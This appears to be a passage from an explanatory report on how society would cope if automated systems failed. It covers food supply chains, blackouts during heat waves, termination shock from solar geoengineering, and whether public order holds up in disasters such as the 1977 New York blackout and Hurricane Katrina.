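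In April 2025, hackers attacked two British food retailers, Marks & Spencer and the Co-op. Marks & Spencer stopped taking online orders, which are mainly for clothes and household goods, for more than six weeks, and expected to lose about £300 million in profit from the attack. Its food shops stayed open with gaps on the shelves, and the company reported extra waste and transport costs because staff had to work manually. The Co-op's shelves also had gaps, which mattered most in remote places such as some Scottish islands, where residents have few other shops. The National Audit Office found that the country's overall food supply held up.

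The attacks caused little hunger partly because the companies still had people who could do some of the work by hand, and partly because their competitors were still working. Customers could go to another supermarket, and shops could buy from another wholesaler. Competitors offer less protection if they use the same software. In November 2024, ransomware struck Blue Yonder, which sells supply-chain software to many retailers. The attack disrupted deliveries to shops of the British supermarket chain Morrisons, which had to switch to a backup process. A similar attack on a supplier that all the big supermarkets used could disrupt them all at once, which is called a common-mode failure.

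### A long power cut

Losing electricity is much worse than losing software, because it also stops refrigerators, tills, water pumps and the pumps at filling stations. Defra believes that a national power cut would quickly disrupt the food supply and could cause shortages. Britain has not had one, so the best evidence on its readiness comes from Mighty Oak, a national exercise in 2023. It showed that many of the government's plans would not keep food, water and other essential services going, and led to a recommendation for a detailed food plan that would start automatically. In 2024, Defra decided that a full plan would cost too much for such an unlikely event, and is now preparing a more basic one.

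Food companies would have to carry out any such plan, but they have had little part in the preparations. Only one of the seven food-related exercises since 2023 included them, and several companies told the auditors that they had never seen the government's response plans. Defra has no power to give supermarkets orders in an emergency.

A shortage of electricity would be easier to manage than a complete blackout. Agriculture uses only about 1% of the UK's electricity and food production about 3%, according to Defra's *United Kingdom Food Security Digest 2025*, so the government could ration power and still protect them. But some food businesses do not know whether they would get priority. Farms could keep working for a while on stored fuel. In Defra's farm survey, 98% of farms use red diesel, the lower-taxed fuel for farm machinery, and 27% have solar power.

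Tim Lang, who led the report *Just in Case*, spent two years investigating whether the British public is prepared for food shocks. In *Food in shocking times*, he explains that the answer depends on the shock. His report describes about 15 risks, and he told a UK parliamentary committee that severed cables were among the big ones. At a farmers' conference in February 2026, he said that a long pursuit of efficiency had left British food supply chains unable to withstand increasing shocks (Fruitnet, 2026). He has also called the distribution centres a "sitting duck" for drones and cyberattacks.

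Recent events are evidence against the strongest version of this claim. Food remained available through the pandemic, the war in Ukraine and the cyberattacks, usually with little government help, because companies wanted to keep selling and could buy from other suppliers around the world. People still suffered, mainly because prices rose. In March 2023 they were 19.2% higher than a year before. But companies need working telephones, payments and lorries to switch suppliers. Lang's warning is therefore more convincing for a failure that hits every company at once, and the National Audit Office agrees that nobody has tested such a failure.

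The government's own deliveries could not replace the supermarkets. During the pandemic, Defra spent £200 million on 4.7 million food boxes for people whose health made shopping unsafe. If each box fed one person for a week, the whole programme supplied about as much food as the UK's population of nearly 70 million eats in half a day.

Some countries keep larger reserves. Finland's government owns about nine months' supply of grain, which private companies store under contract. Sweden has started to build a grain reserve and is testing mobile generators for important food sites. It is also considering mobile mills, since few households could turn raw grain into bread. Norway can require companies to hold more stock and pays for it. The National Audit Office did not check how well any of these measures work.

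Grain reserves and household stocks protect against different failures. Nine months of grain would help after a bad harvest or a loss of imports, but would be little use in the first week after mills, bakeries and lorries stopped. Food already in people's kitchens would cover that week. Lang and colleagues want the government to advise people better on what food to store, how to keep it safe and how to prepare it in an emergency. Storing two weeks' food would give distributors more time to organise deliveries by hand, but poorer households may lack the money or space, so a government that relied on this would have to help them.

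### Harvests without industry

Moersdorf and colleagues estimated how harvests would change if the whole world lost its electricity, and with it most of its industry. They list four possible causes: nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, whose electromagnetic pulse can destroy electronics; an extreme solar storm; coordinated cyberattacks on power grids; and a pandemic so deadly that people stop going to work. The large transformers that a pulse or a storm could destroy take 12 to 24 months to make, even when industry is running normally.

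The researchers divided the world's farmland into squares about nine kilometres across at the equator. For each square, they gathered yields from around 2010 for maize, rice, soya and wheat, which together provide 57% of the calories in the human diet. They also collected data on the nitrogen and pesticides farmers applied, how much land they irrigated, whether they used machines, and the local climate and soil. They then fitted a statistical model for each crop:

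ln(expected yield) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₚxₚ

Each x is one of these conditions, such as kilograms of nitrogen per hectare, and its β measures how strongly yield varies with it when the others stay the same. Because the formula gives the logarithm of the yield, changing one condition by a given amount changes the yield by a fixed percentage. To predict harvests after the disaster, Moersdorf and colleagues replaced today's values of x with the ones they expected farmers to face.

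In the first year, farmers still have machines and fuel. The world holds diesel stocks equivalent to about 147 million tonnes of oil, and agriculture uses about 111 million tonnes of oil products a year. Fertiliser factories have stopped, so farmers have only leftover stock, roughly a tenth of the usual amount. The study assumes about the same for pesticides. Irrigation with powered pumps stops at once. From the second year, fuel, fertiliser and pesticides are gone, and farmers have only working cattle and their manure.

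| Crop | Fall in yield in the first year | Fall in yield from the second year |
|---|---|---|
| Maize | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soya | 15% | 42% |
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |

The losses are greatest where farming is most industrial. From the second year, yields fall by almost 48% in North America and by up to 75% in parts of Central Europe. In Africa, where many farmers buy few inputs, yields fall by about 26% on average over both periods.

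The model compares different places at one time rather than following farms that lost their inputs, so its forecast is probably too optimistic. Many of the fields farmed without machines in the data belong to people who have always farmed that way and have the tools, animals and suitable seed. A farmer in Iowa who ran out of diesel would have none of these. At the study's assumed rate of one working animal per five hectares, a 500-hectare farm would need 100 cattle trained to pull a plough. Moersdorf and colleagues acknowledge that they had no data on farmers' knowledge, seed supplies or crop varieties, and expect that most of the factors they left out would make the losses worse. An earlier estimate, based on a review of existing research, was that yields would fall by 60%, to pre-industrial levels.

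The scenario is a worst case, though, because every region loses its industry together and nobody has restored any of it by the second year. The data also have flaws. The model predicts that rice would yield over 10% more without pesticides, which the researchers think may come from mismatched data. And a harvest that falls by half does not have to halve the food people eat. A country that had been feeding half its grain to animals could give people as much grain as before by keeping hardly any livestock, though they would lose most of their meat and milk.

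Several members of the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which looks for ways to feed people after global catastrophes, helped write the study. Research on disasters that block sunlight has explored foods such as protein from microbes fed on natural gas, sugar made from wood, and seaweed. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) considers an even more extreme case, in which nobody can grow crops or catch fish but the infrastructure is undamaged. Most of the proposed substitutes need some industry, so they would be of little use if the power stations and factories had stopped. People would then have to rely mainly on older farming methods, perhaps supplemented by simple techniques such as extracting nutrients from leaves.

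Moersdorf and colleagues therefore regard the first year as time to prepare. While tractors still run, people could build wagons and hand tools, set up ways to communicate without the grid, and start rotating crops to control pests and maintain the soil. Small farms that still use traditional methods could teach the others. The world's food reserves usually last four to seven months, which would cover part of the shortfall if countries kept trading. The researchers warn that governments might instead ban exports for fear of running short, so some countries could go hungry while others had enough.

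### What would run out first

If the AI and other software failed but nothing else did, farmers would still have their land, diesel, fertiliser and machines. The first shortages would appear in the shops, probably within days, because distributors could not send food where people needed it. The country would have to start a crude manual system before the food in homes and nearby shops ran out. United Natural Foods took about three weeks to restore its main systems, but it made some deliveries before then. A national effort to send out a few basic foods might start about as quickly as those deliveries did, if the distribution centres still had staff who knew how to organise it and if unrest over food did not stop the lorries.

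Shortages of inputs would take longer to affect most people. A shortage of carbon dioxide would be one of the first to do so. Food and drink manufacturers use the gas in many processes, and some had to stop or change production when supplies ran short in 2018 and 2022. A lack of fertiliser would mostly affect the next harvest. Britain imports about half of the nitrogen its farms use and gets the rest from manure. Its only producer of ammonium nitrate fertiliser has closed its ammonia plant and now imports the ammonia. A failure of AI would cause these shortages only if it also kept power stations, factories or ports out of action for months.

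Lost farming skills would be the last problem to matter, because farmers could keep using the methods they know until diesel ran out. They would then have to learn older methods and teach them to a far larger workforce than today's. About 453,000 people work in British agriculture, well under 1% of the population. Even then, a lack of draft animals, tools and suitable seed would probably hold them back at least as much as a lack of knowledge.

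A country would first miss warehouse planners who can work out, with a telephone and a list, which lorry should take what to which shop. AI can take over this work more easily than lorry driving or tractor repair, and a supermarket has little commercial reason to keep people in practice. Changes in machinery could make farming more vulnerable too. Manufacturers have shown prototypes of self-driving tractors without a cab, and if the guidance on one failed, even an experienced farmer would have no seat or steering wheel from which to take over.

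## What if the automatic control of heating, cooling or the climate stopped?

"Climate control" usually means the heating and air conditioning that keep rooms habitable, but it can also mean deliberately cooling the planet with reflective particles in the upper atmosphere, which no state does at scale. Heating and air conditioning can stop in seconds, and people may start to die within days, because households can't store a week's warmth or coolness as they can a week's food. A planetary cooling programme could stop for months before temperatures rose much, but the resulting warming could last for decades.

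### Losing the network and losing the power

A thermostat compares a room's temperature with the chosen setting and switches a boiler, heat pump or air conditioner on or off. In an office block, a computer does this for hundreds of rooms and follows a timetable. A district heating company heats water at a central plant and pumps it through insulated pipes to whole neighbourhoods, where equipment in each building passes the heat to the radiators. Its controllers send out hotter water when the weather gets colder. Electricity companies can also signal thousands of air conditioners to pause for a few minutes when supply is short on a hot afternoon. AI is mostly an addition to these systems, predicting the weather and people's habits to find settings that use less energy.

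If only the internet connection fails, most heating and cooling should keep working. Owners can't change the temperature from a phone, but the thermostat on the wall still works, and an office's control computer follows its last timetable. The lost connection itself stops heating only where the equipment needs a remote server to run. The electricity company can no longer reduce demand by adjusting customers' thermostats remotely, so it may have to cut off whole districts instead.

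An attacker who reaches the controllers can do more damage. In January 2024, hackers sent commands that made the controllers of a district heating company in Lviv, Ukraine, report false measurements. According to the security company Dragos, more than 600 apartment buildings went without heating in sub-zero weather, and repairs took almost two days. A mistake at a shared service could also disturb the grid. If one company controls a million air conditioners, each drawing 3 kilowatts, a faulty command that stops them all cuts demand by 3,000 megawatts, close to the size of the largest data-centre event in Virginia.

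When the power fails, nearly all heating and cooling stops. Even a gas boiler usually needs electricity for its controls, fan and pump. How fast a home then cools depends on the building. If it is 20 °C indoors and 0 °C outside, a draughty house where the gap between indoor and outdoor temperature halves every day falls to 10 °C after one day and 5 °C after two. A well-insulated house where the gap halves every three days is still almost 13 °C after two. Millions of Texans lost power in a freeze in February 2021, and the state's health department attributed 246 deaths to the storm, most from exposure to cold.

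### A blackout during a heat wave

*How Blackouts during Heat Waves Amplify Mortality and Morbidity Risk* (Stone, Gronlund and colleagues, 2023) estimates what would happen if Atlanta, Detroit or Phoenix lost all power in a five-day heat wave. The researchers simulated outdoor temperatures for every square kilometre during a severe recent heat wave in each city, then used a second model to calculate temperatures inside houses and apartment blocks. They placed a simulated population in those homes, matching the real one in age, sex and income, and estimated each person's heat exposure using survey data on how people spend their day.

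In the blackout, every home loses power for 48 hours, and engineers restore it over the next 72, starting with homes near substations. Everyone stays at home and opens the windows whenever this would help. The total length of 120 hours is realistic, since it is about the median for recent American blackouts affecting at least a million customers.

| City | Homes with central air conditioning | Average temperature experienced, power on | Average temperature experienced, power off | Estimated heat deaths, power on | Estimated heat deaths, power off |
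|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 94% | 25.9 °C | 28.1 °C | 2 | 6 |
| Detroit | 53% | 25.3 °C | 26.9 °C | 107 | 221 |
| Phoenix | 99% | 26.3 °C | 32.7 °C | 19 | about 13,250 |

Stone and colleagues estimate that the blackout would roughly double deaths in Detroit and triple them in Atlanta. In Phoenix, it would multiply them by almost 700 and kill nearly 1% of the population. They also estimate that more than half the people of Phoenix would need emergency care, in a city with fewer than 3,000 emergency beds.

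The Phoenix figures are probably much too high because of how the researchers converted heat into deaths. Existing studies link deaths to outdoor temperature, so Stone and colleagues had to translate indoor heat into an equivalent outdoor temperature. They worked out how much the heat people experience normally rises when it gets hotter outside, then reversed the relationship. But an air-conditioned home hardly warms on a hotter day, so this method can turn a few extra degrees indoors into a very large rise in the equivalent outdoor temperature.

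About 10 in every 100,000 Americans die in an ordinary five days. The Phoenix estimate of 917 heat deaths per 100,000 is around ninety times that. In the mortality curve the researchers used for Phoenix, each extra degree raises deaths by about 5.5%. By a rough calculation, a ninetyfold increase at that rate would take more than 80 °C of extra outdoor heat, but the curve's quoted range is only about 33 °C to 41 °C. Many people in hot countries also live through indoor temperatures of 33 °C, although they are more used to them.

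Stone and colleagues defend the estimate by comparing it with homeless people in the Phoenix area, about 1.6% of whom died from heat in 2021. But those deaths occurred over a whole warm season, and homeless people are often in poorer health. The study also leaves out evacuation, cooling centres with generators, and people driving somewhere cooler. On the other hand, it assumes hospitals work normally, which they could not do with so many patients. A long blackout in a Phoenix heat wave would be very dangerous, but the study does not give a reliable estimate of the number of deaths.

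Among Atlanta, Detroit and Phoenix, Detroit has by far the highest death rate with the power on, because many of its homes lack air conditioning. Air conditioning prevents deaths in ordinary summers, but a city that relies on it loses more protection when the power fails. Reflective roofs and street trees keep working without electricity, software or trained staff. In the model, highly reflective roofs reduce blackout deaths by 21% in Atlanta, 23% in Detroit and 66% in Phoenix, and shading half of each street with trees reduces them by 14%, 19% and 27% respectively.

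AI plays no part in this scenario. An AI failure would matter if it caused or prolonged the blackout, but people in a home that loses only its AI can still turn on the air conditioner by hand.

### Cooling the planet

The best-studied method of cooling the planet is stratospheric aerosol injection. Aircraft would release sulphur dioxide or another substance into the stratosphere, the layer above most weather, where it would form tiny particles that reflect sunlight. Volcanoes sometimes do the same. According to *The Geoengineering Put* (2026), an economics paper, the eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 released about 20 million tons of sulphur dioxide and cooled the planet by about 0.5 °C over the next two years.

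The particles soon fall out, so the aircraft would have to keep flying. *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering* (Parker and Irvine, 2018) uses a particle lifetime of about one year, meaning that the fraction left after t years is e^(−t). If flights stopped, 92% of the particles would remain after one month and 50% after a little over eight months. Carbon dioxide lasts far longer and the particles do not remove it, so if emissions continue, the programme has to offset more warming each year. *The Geoengineering Put* calls the gap between the actual temperature and what it would be without the programme "ecological debt".

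Someone also has to decide how much to inject and where. In climate simulations, a feedback controller can do this. *Advocating Feedback Control for Human-Earth System Applications* (2024) describes a design with three targets, which correspond roughly to the planet's average temperature, the difference between north and south, and the difference between the equator and the poles. Injecting at different latitudes changes the three in different proportions. For each target, a simple controller can use a rule such as

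dose = planned dose + a × (this year's error) + b × (sum of all errors so far),

where the error is the measured temperature minus the target, and a and b are fixed numbers. If the planet is too warm this year, the second term raises the dose. If it stays slightly too warm for years, the sum grows and the third term raises the dose further until the error disappears. The calculation would fit in a spreadsheet, although somebody still has to measure the temperatures and choose a and b well.

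Schroeder de Witt and Hornigold (2019), in *Stratospheric Aerosol Injection as a Deep Reinforcement Learning Problem*, proposed giving the task to machine learning. They wanted finer control because simulations suggest that crude injection can badly disrupt regional climates, including in India and West Africa. Their controller would divide the planet into 73 bands of latitude and choose one of ten doses for each band every year, which gives 10⁷³ possible combinations. It would learn by trial and error in a simulation, guided by a score such as

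−max(α_P|ΔP| + α_T|ΔT|),

where ΔP and ΔT are the changes in a place's rainfall and temperature from before industrialisation, and α_P and α_T set how much each matters. The maximum picks out the place with the largest change, so the controller improves its score only by helping that place.

The climate model they chose needs about 15 hours of computing for each simulated year, which is far too slow for this kind of learning. They planned to train a neural network on 2,000 of the model's outputs to imitate it in milliseconds, then check the resulting injection plans in the full model. They did not report a trained controller. The proposed score covers only ten years at a time and includes no penalty for leaving the world dependent on further injections, so training would not reward a controller for keeping the programme small enough to stop safely.

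### How fast the planet would warm

If a large solar geoengineering programme ended suddenly, temperatures would rise rapidly towards the level they would have reached without it. This is called termination shock. Parker and Irvine give three conditions for it: the programme must have been producing substantial cooling, must stop suddenly, and must stay off for many months or longer.

The oceans warm slowly, which delays the shock. In simulations that Parker and Irvine cite, about a quarter of the eventual warming arrives within a year of a sudden change in the energy reaching the Earth, half within a decade, and three-quarters within a century. Stopping a programme that had been offsetting 1 °C of warming would therefore add about 0.5 °C in the first decade, on top of any warming already under way. That increase equals the peak warming per decade in a scenario with very high emissions and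 no programme. If people will accept at most 0.2 °C of extra warming per decade, a programme could offset up to about 0.4 °C and still stop overnight. A larger one could end safely if its operators reduced it gradually, taking about 50 years for each degree.

*Double Catastrophe* (Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra, 2013) cites simulations in which temperatures rise by around 2 °C per decade, ten times the rate of warming at the time. By the half-in-a-decade rule, a programme would have to be masking about 4 °C of warming to cause this. Most simulations assume something close to a worst case, in which the programme offsets all further warming under very high emissions and then ends instantly and permanently. They show what could happen if a very large programme stopped, but are of little use for judging the risk from a modest one.

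### A second disaster for the survivors

Governments would have a strong reason to keep such a programme going, but Baum and colleagues describe a scenario in which a pandemic, a nuclear war or another global catastrophe leaves society unable to continue it. The particles fall out over the next few years, and the survivors face a second disaster.

Suppose a pandemic has killed much of humanity and ended trade between regions. The survivors live in farming communities that use up their fertiliser and fuel and return to manual work. Baum and colleagues think they could probably manage, as people did for most of history, if nothing else went wrong. Then the temperature rises by several degrees in a decade. A few days of extreme heat while crops are flowering or setting seed can ruin a harvest. Farmers can store food from good years, but they would no longer know which crops suit their region,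 and they might not have the right seed anyway. The scientists who could have advised them have lost their satellites and computers. Moersdorf and colleagues estimated harvest losses for a world without industry, but they did not include such a change in climate.

In the version with a nuclear war, smoke from burning cities first cools the planet. The smoke and the particles then clear, so the survivors have to adapt to sudden cold and then to rapid warming.

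Baum and colleagues can't rule out human extinction, but they call their account exploratory and do not estimate how likely extinction is. They say almost nothing is known about how an already collapsed society would cope with such warming. They also describe milder cases. If a single country ran the programme and collapsed, other countries could take over the injections or phase them out slowly.

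They then compare two dangers. With several simplifying assumptions, a programme reduces the risk of civilisation's permanent destruction only if

(chance that climate change alone destroys civilisation) > (chance that another catastrophe does so because the cooling stopped).

For example, suppose the chance on the left is 0.5%. If a worldwide collapse has a 5% chance of happening during the programme, and the added warming has a 20% chance of turning it into permanent destruction, the right side is 1%, and the programme makes things worse. If the chance of collapse is 1% instead, the right side falls to 0.2%, and the programme helps. Nobody knows the real values of these numbers. The comparison also leaves out the suffering that a programme might prevent in the far more likely futures where civilisation survives either way.

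In the double catastrophe, collapse usually comes first and causes the automated system to fail, whereas the argument about dependence has the failure causing the collapse. The double catastrophe is therefore mainly relevant to how well people could survive and recover. Baum and colleagues do mention that the programme itself could cause the initial collapse, by leading to a war between countries that want cooling and countries that do not.

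### Backups, and who would keep them

Parker and Irvine conclude that termination shock is much less likely than earlier writers assumed. A large cooling programme would use hundreds of aircraft at many airfields, so terrorists would struggle to destroy enough of them to stop it. Even if they succeeded, any capable country with spare aircraft would have months to resume the flights. The programme would also be cheap. Even at a high estimate of $50 billion for equipment and $12.5 billion a year in running costs, world economic output would have to fall by more than 90% before the programme cost the 20 largest economies over 1% of their remaining output. By comparison, the Second World War reduced Europe's output by 21%.

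But a country that had lost most of its economy might lack the fuel, spare parts and engineers for the flights, even if it could afford them on paper. Parker and Irvine accept that backups would not help if a catastrophe disabled every capable country at once. Baum and colleagues worry most about this case, so the two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both recommend giving many countries the ability to inject particles.

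McKinnon, in *The Panglossian politics of the geoclique*, replies that politics would make these safeguards much harder to put in place than they sound. Countries and companies would have to trust one another for decades, perhaps centuries. Spreading the work across countries doesn't always make it safer either. If China made the aircraft, Russia the nozzles and Iran the sulphur compounds, a disaster in any of them could stop the whole programme, just as losing one input could stop a waterworks that needs 20. Such a programme needs several complete copies, and a country that owned one would have great power over the others. McKinnon expects a race to build these backups, in which countries might sabotage the shared system or each other's equipment to take control of the planet's temperature.

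A country that sabotaged the shared system would presumably still want the cooling to continue, so sabotage alone would not cause termination shock. The danger is a conflict that destroys the backups too. McKinnon doesn't estimate how likely this is. She argues that when losses could be so large and people understand how they might happen, governments should not plan on states cooperating. She also points out that states could have afforded to cut emissions for decades and did not, which is a good reason to doubt that they will take a cheap precaution. Parker and Irvine themselves cite New Orleans and Fukushima as failures to protect important infrastructure, and admit that a robust system is possible but not guaranteed.

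Events in 2026 give some support to her doubts about politics. Lazard (2026) writes in *Planetary Power* that states and companies increasingly seem to be pursuing these technologies for strategic advantage, while rules lag behind. Green Prophet's *Stardust's solar geoengineered $10 billion plan to blot out the sun* (2026) reports that Stardust, an Israeli-American company that hopes to sell to governments, has raised $75 million to develop its own reflective particles and the systems to disperse and monitor them. If one company owned all of these, its customers would depend on it, though they might be able to switch to ordinary sulphur dioxide.

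Actual releases remain tiny. The start-up Make Sunsets launches balloons of sulphur dioxide and sells "cooling credits", according to Green Prophet. Stardust planned its first outdoor experiments for as early as April 2026, according to IO+'s *Serious concerns about Stardust's sunlight-reflecting particles* (2026), and critics including the Cornell researcher Douglas MacMartin said it was moving too fast. *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question* (Gruener, 2026) sets out 45 research activities because, after six decades of work, nobody knows whether the world could ever use aerosol injection responsibly.

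The number of countries that could run a programme is also uncertain. The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports a researcher's finding that rogue actors are unlikely to take control of the Earth's temperature. This makes reckless deployment less of a worry. But if the reason is that few can afford it, fewer countries could also take over when a programme failed, and Parker and Irvine's argument relies on several being able to do so.

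### What AI would add

The world would depend on a large cooling programme whether or not AI ran it, because the planet would warm if the aircraft stopped flying.

Losing only the AI would be much less serious. The controllers in these designs choose a dose about once a year, so operators could repeat last year's dose while they repaired or replaced the software. If greenhouse gases are adding 0.2 °C of warming per decade, a year without adjustment would let the average temperature rise by about 0.02 °C. Some regions might get a worse pattern of rainfall than a fine-grained AI controller would have given them. But the cooling programme would continue, though less effectively, so this alone does not amount to dependence on AI.

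AI could make a complete stop more likely if the same software also flew the aircraft, scheduled their maintenance and ordered their supplies. Parker and Irvine say that a cyberattack might disable the whole system at once, whereas a physical attack would have to hit many airfields. Backup fleets would not help if they ran the same software. An attacker could also corrupt the measurements, so that the controller chose the wrong doses while appearing to work normally. Because the climate responds slowly, scientists would have time to notice this if they had independent measurements and still knew how to interpret them.

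The larger danger is that people might forget how to restart the programme. After a sudden stop, they would have only months to do so before temperatures rose appreciably. The United States needed years to relearn how to make the warhead material Fogbank, but it had working warheads in the meantime. If AI had designed the injections and run the fleet for a generation, a country might own spare aircraft but have nobody who could plan a season's flights. To stay able to run the programme without AI, it would need crews who regularly fly injection missions and scientists who sometimes set the doses themselves.

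## Does law and order break down when essential services fail?

A government distributing food by hand needs its lorries to get through, its people to wait their turn and its police officers to come to work. The last step in the argument about collapse is the claim that these things stop happening once essential services have failed for long enough.

Suppose a region loses electricity, telephones and card payments for several weeks. The government can't pay its staff or tell people when food will arrive. Police stations receive no emergency calls, and some officers stay at home to protect their families, so thieves are less likely to be arrested. People who would never steal begin to expect that others will, and shoppers who expect empty shelves tomorrow have a reason to grab more than their share today. Once enough people do this, those who still queue go home with nothing, and they stop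 queuing too.

Any of these steps may not happen. For example, officers may work for a month without pay, and neighbours may guard a shop together. The final step is the hardest to predict because it depends on what people expect of one another.

### How a crowd can tip

Granovetter (1978) showed in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* that small differences between people can greatly change how far a riot spreads. In his model, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must join a riot before they do. Someone with a threshold of 0 will start a riot alone. Others wait because joining becomes safer as the crowd grows and the police are less likely to catch any one rioter.

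In Granovetter's example, 100 people are in a square, and each has a different threshold, from 0 to 99, for how many others must be rioting before they join in. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the riot would end after the first window, because nobody would be willing to be the second rioter. Granovetter points out that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker, although the two crowds are almost identical.

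In general, if F(x) is the share of the crowd with thresholds of x or less, and r(t) is the share rioting at step t, then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t)),

and the riot stops growing when r = F(r). Granovetter also tried thresholds that follow a bell curve around an average of 25. When he increased their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they vary, the final number of rioters rose slowly to about six. Just above a standard deviation of 12.2, it jumped to nearly 100.

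A blackout would probably lower many people's thresholds for joining a riot a little, because darkness and dead telephones make arrest less likely. With a standard deviation of 10, the formula gives about three rioters if the average threshold is 22, and almost 100 if it is 21. Two cities could therefore suffer the same small loss of policing and have very different amounts of rioting.

Chance also affects how many people riot. If crowds of 100 form at random in a city whose residents' thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 99%, about half the crowds will produce no rioters or only one, usually because nobody present is willing to start. Friendships can also change the result. When Granovetter gave friends more influence than strangers, the crowd in which everyone had rioted usually produced a single rioter. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a small amount of randomness in how individuals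 behave makes the outcome less sensitive to such details, and so more predictable.

The model shows how order could break down quickly, but not how likely this is. People's thresholds are hard to measure before a riot and depend on the situation. For example, a large police presence deters most people but may provoke a few. The same mechanism can spread good conduct, since some people will help a stranger only after seeing others do so.

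### Four blackouts and a flood

Recent history offers several tests of whether order survives when services fail.

| Event | Duration | Conditions beforehand | Police | Public conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, July 1977 | About 25 hours, starting after dark | Near-bankrupt city, high crime and unemployment | City had laid off thousands of officers | Looting or damage at about 1,600 shops, more than 1,000 fires, about 3,800 arrests |
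| New York, August 2003 | Up to about 29 hours, starting in the afternoon | Much lower crime, sounder city finances | Larger force, quickly on the streets | Little looting, no more arrests than usual |
| New Orleans, August 2005 | Weeks of flooding | Poverty, violent crime, weak courts | Hundreds of officers cut off, radios down | Some looting, extent unknown |
| Venezuela, March 2019 | Several days, longer in places | Hyperinflation, shortages, two rival presidents | Often slow to intervene in Maracaibo | Looting of about 500 businesses in Maracaibo, far less in Caracas |
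| Spain and Portugal, April 2025 | About 10 to 16 hours, starting at midday | Stable governments, working welfare systems | Spain deployed about 30,000 officers | No widespread looting |

Duration alone doesn't explain disorder, because the calmer of the two New York blackouts lasted at least as long. Looting in 1977 began soon after the lights went out, well before anyone could have gone hungry, and thieves drove some 50 new cars out of a Bronx showroom. The power cut seems to have mattered mainly because it gave people cover and overstretched the police. *Blackout Looting!* (1979), a study of that night by Robert Curvin and Bruce Porter, describes experienced criminals starting the looting, teenagers joining them, and ordinary residents following later, which is the order Granovetter's model would predict.

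Lower crime may explain the difference between the two nights better than inequality does, since incomes in New York were more unequal in 2003 than in 1977. The city had more than 1,500 murders in 1977 and about 600 in 2003, so by 2003 it probably had fewer people ready to start looting and more officers free to stop them. Shopkeepers in 2003 also had a few hours of daylight to lock up. But darkness alone does not cause riots, since New York had stayed calm through another night-time blackout in 1965.

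In Venezuela, hunger and distrust probably played a larger part. Hyperinflation had made cash scarce, so when card payments stopped, many people couldn't buy food even where shops were open. Maracaibo had already endured months of power cuts, and residents had little reason to believe official promises of a quick repair. Engineers who disputed the government's claim of sabotage blamed poor maintenance and the emigration of experienced staff. If they were right, lost skills helped prolong the blackout. Caracas had much less looting under the same national government, but the government also gave the capital priority for electricity.

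During the blackout in Spain and Portugal, people directed traffic, shared battery radios and walked home. Their behaviour is encouraging because it shows that an enormous blackout need not cause disorder on the first evening, but the power was back before most households could run short of food.

These cases suggest that disorder is more likely where policing is weak and people already distrust the authorities. They can't show how much each factor matters, because distrust, poverty and weak policing tend to occur together.

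### What people do in disasters

Disaster researchers are more hopeful. Their field grew in the late 1940s and early 1950s, when the American government wanted to know whether the public would panic after a nuclear attack. *Metaphors Matter* (Tierney, Bevc and Kuligowski, 2006) summarises what researchers have found in real disasters. People rarely panic. They rescue one another before professional help arrives, put aside earlier quarrels, and commit fewer crimes than in normal times. Looting is unusual in American disasters, and when it happens, a few people tend to do it in secret while their neighbours condemn it. In riots, by contrast, groups loot openly, often with local approval.

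Tierney and colleagues also warn against a common circular argument. Journalists report that soldiers have arrived to prevent looting, and when no looting follows, they credit the soldiers. Similarly, police may have prevented disorder in Spain in 2025 and New York in 2003, or there may have been little to prevent.

Fears of looting and panic can themselves lead to deaths. Some people ignore evacuation orders to guard their homes, and officials who fear panic may withhold warnings. After Hurricane Katrina broke the levees around New Orleans in August 2005, newspapers and television described a city controlled by armed gangs. Sun (2013), in *Disaster Mythology and Availability Cascades*, recalls that the police superintendent spoke of babies being raped in the Superdome, the stadium where thousands were sheltering. Reports of murder and child rape there proved groundless. *Disaster mythology*,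 a comparison of the press coverage with earlier research, concludes that the looting reports were mostly repeated second-hand accounts.

Within three days of the storm, the governor and the mayor ordered officers to pursue lawbreakers instead of concentrating on search and rescue. Tierney and colleagues argue that this reduced trapped people's chances of survival. A few days later, police answering a report of gunfire shot six unarmed people on the Danziger Bridge, killing two of them. Officers then covered up the shootings.

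Looting did take place in New Orleans, but nobody has established how much. In 2006, Tierney and colleagues wrote that there was no solid evidence of who took part, why they did it, or how much of what they took the flood would have ruined anyway. Their study was a preliminary reading of newspaper and military reports, so it is better evidence of what journalists and officials believed than of what people did.

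St Croix is an important exception to the usual pattern of cooperation after disasters. Hurricane Hugo damaged many Caribbean islands in 1989, but large-scale looting broke out only there. The sociologist E. L. Quarantelli investigated why. Tierney and colleagues report that he found the storm had destroyed most buildings and left the government almost powerless, and that residents had no idea when help would come. The island also had high crime and deep class and racial resentments, which a tourist economy had made worse. Several of these conditions would probably develop almost anywhere if services failed for long enough. The strongest evidence for cooperation may therefore come from disasters that were too short or too local to create such conditions.

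### When the courts stopped

The best-documented breakdown of law after Katrina took place in the jails and courts. *Criminal Justice Collapse* (Garrett and Tetlow, 2006) describes about 8,000 people who remained in state prisons indefinitely while the courts were closed. Most were poor and accused of minor offences such as public drunkenness or unpaid traffic tickets. The rule of law also requires officials to follow the law, and officials in New Orleans failed to do so for many months.

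Roman, Irazola and Osborne (2007) use interviews and documents in *Washed Away?* to trace the failure through each part of the system. Of 1,668 police officers, about 300 were cut off by floodwater, another 80 were stranded at home, and 147 abandoned their posts. Most of the force therefore stayed on duty, but officers had few boats and hardly any working radios. They had nowhere to hold looters, so they photographed and released them. Evidence from more than 3,000 cases was under water.

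The city jail held more than 7,000 people when the storm arrived, because nearby districts had sent prisoners there for safety. Generators failed, some guards left, and staff needed three days to ferry everyone out by boat. Buses then took the prisoners to different parts of the state. Ross Foote, a retired judge who lived 200 miles north of the city, remembers prisoners arriving without papers or identification, so nobody knew what they were charged with or whether they had been convicted (Aspen Public Radio, 2025). Roman and colleagues cite an estimate that prisons held 500 people past the end of their sentences.

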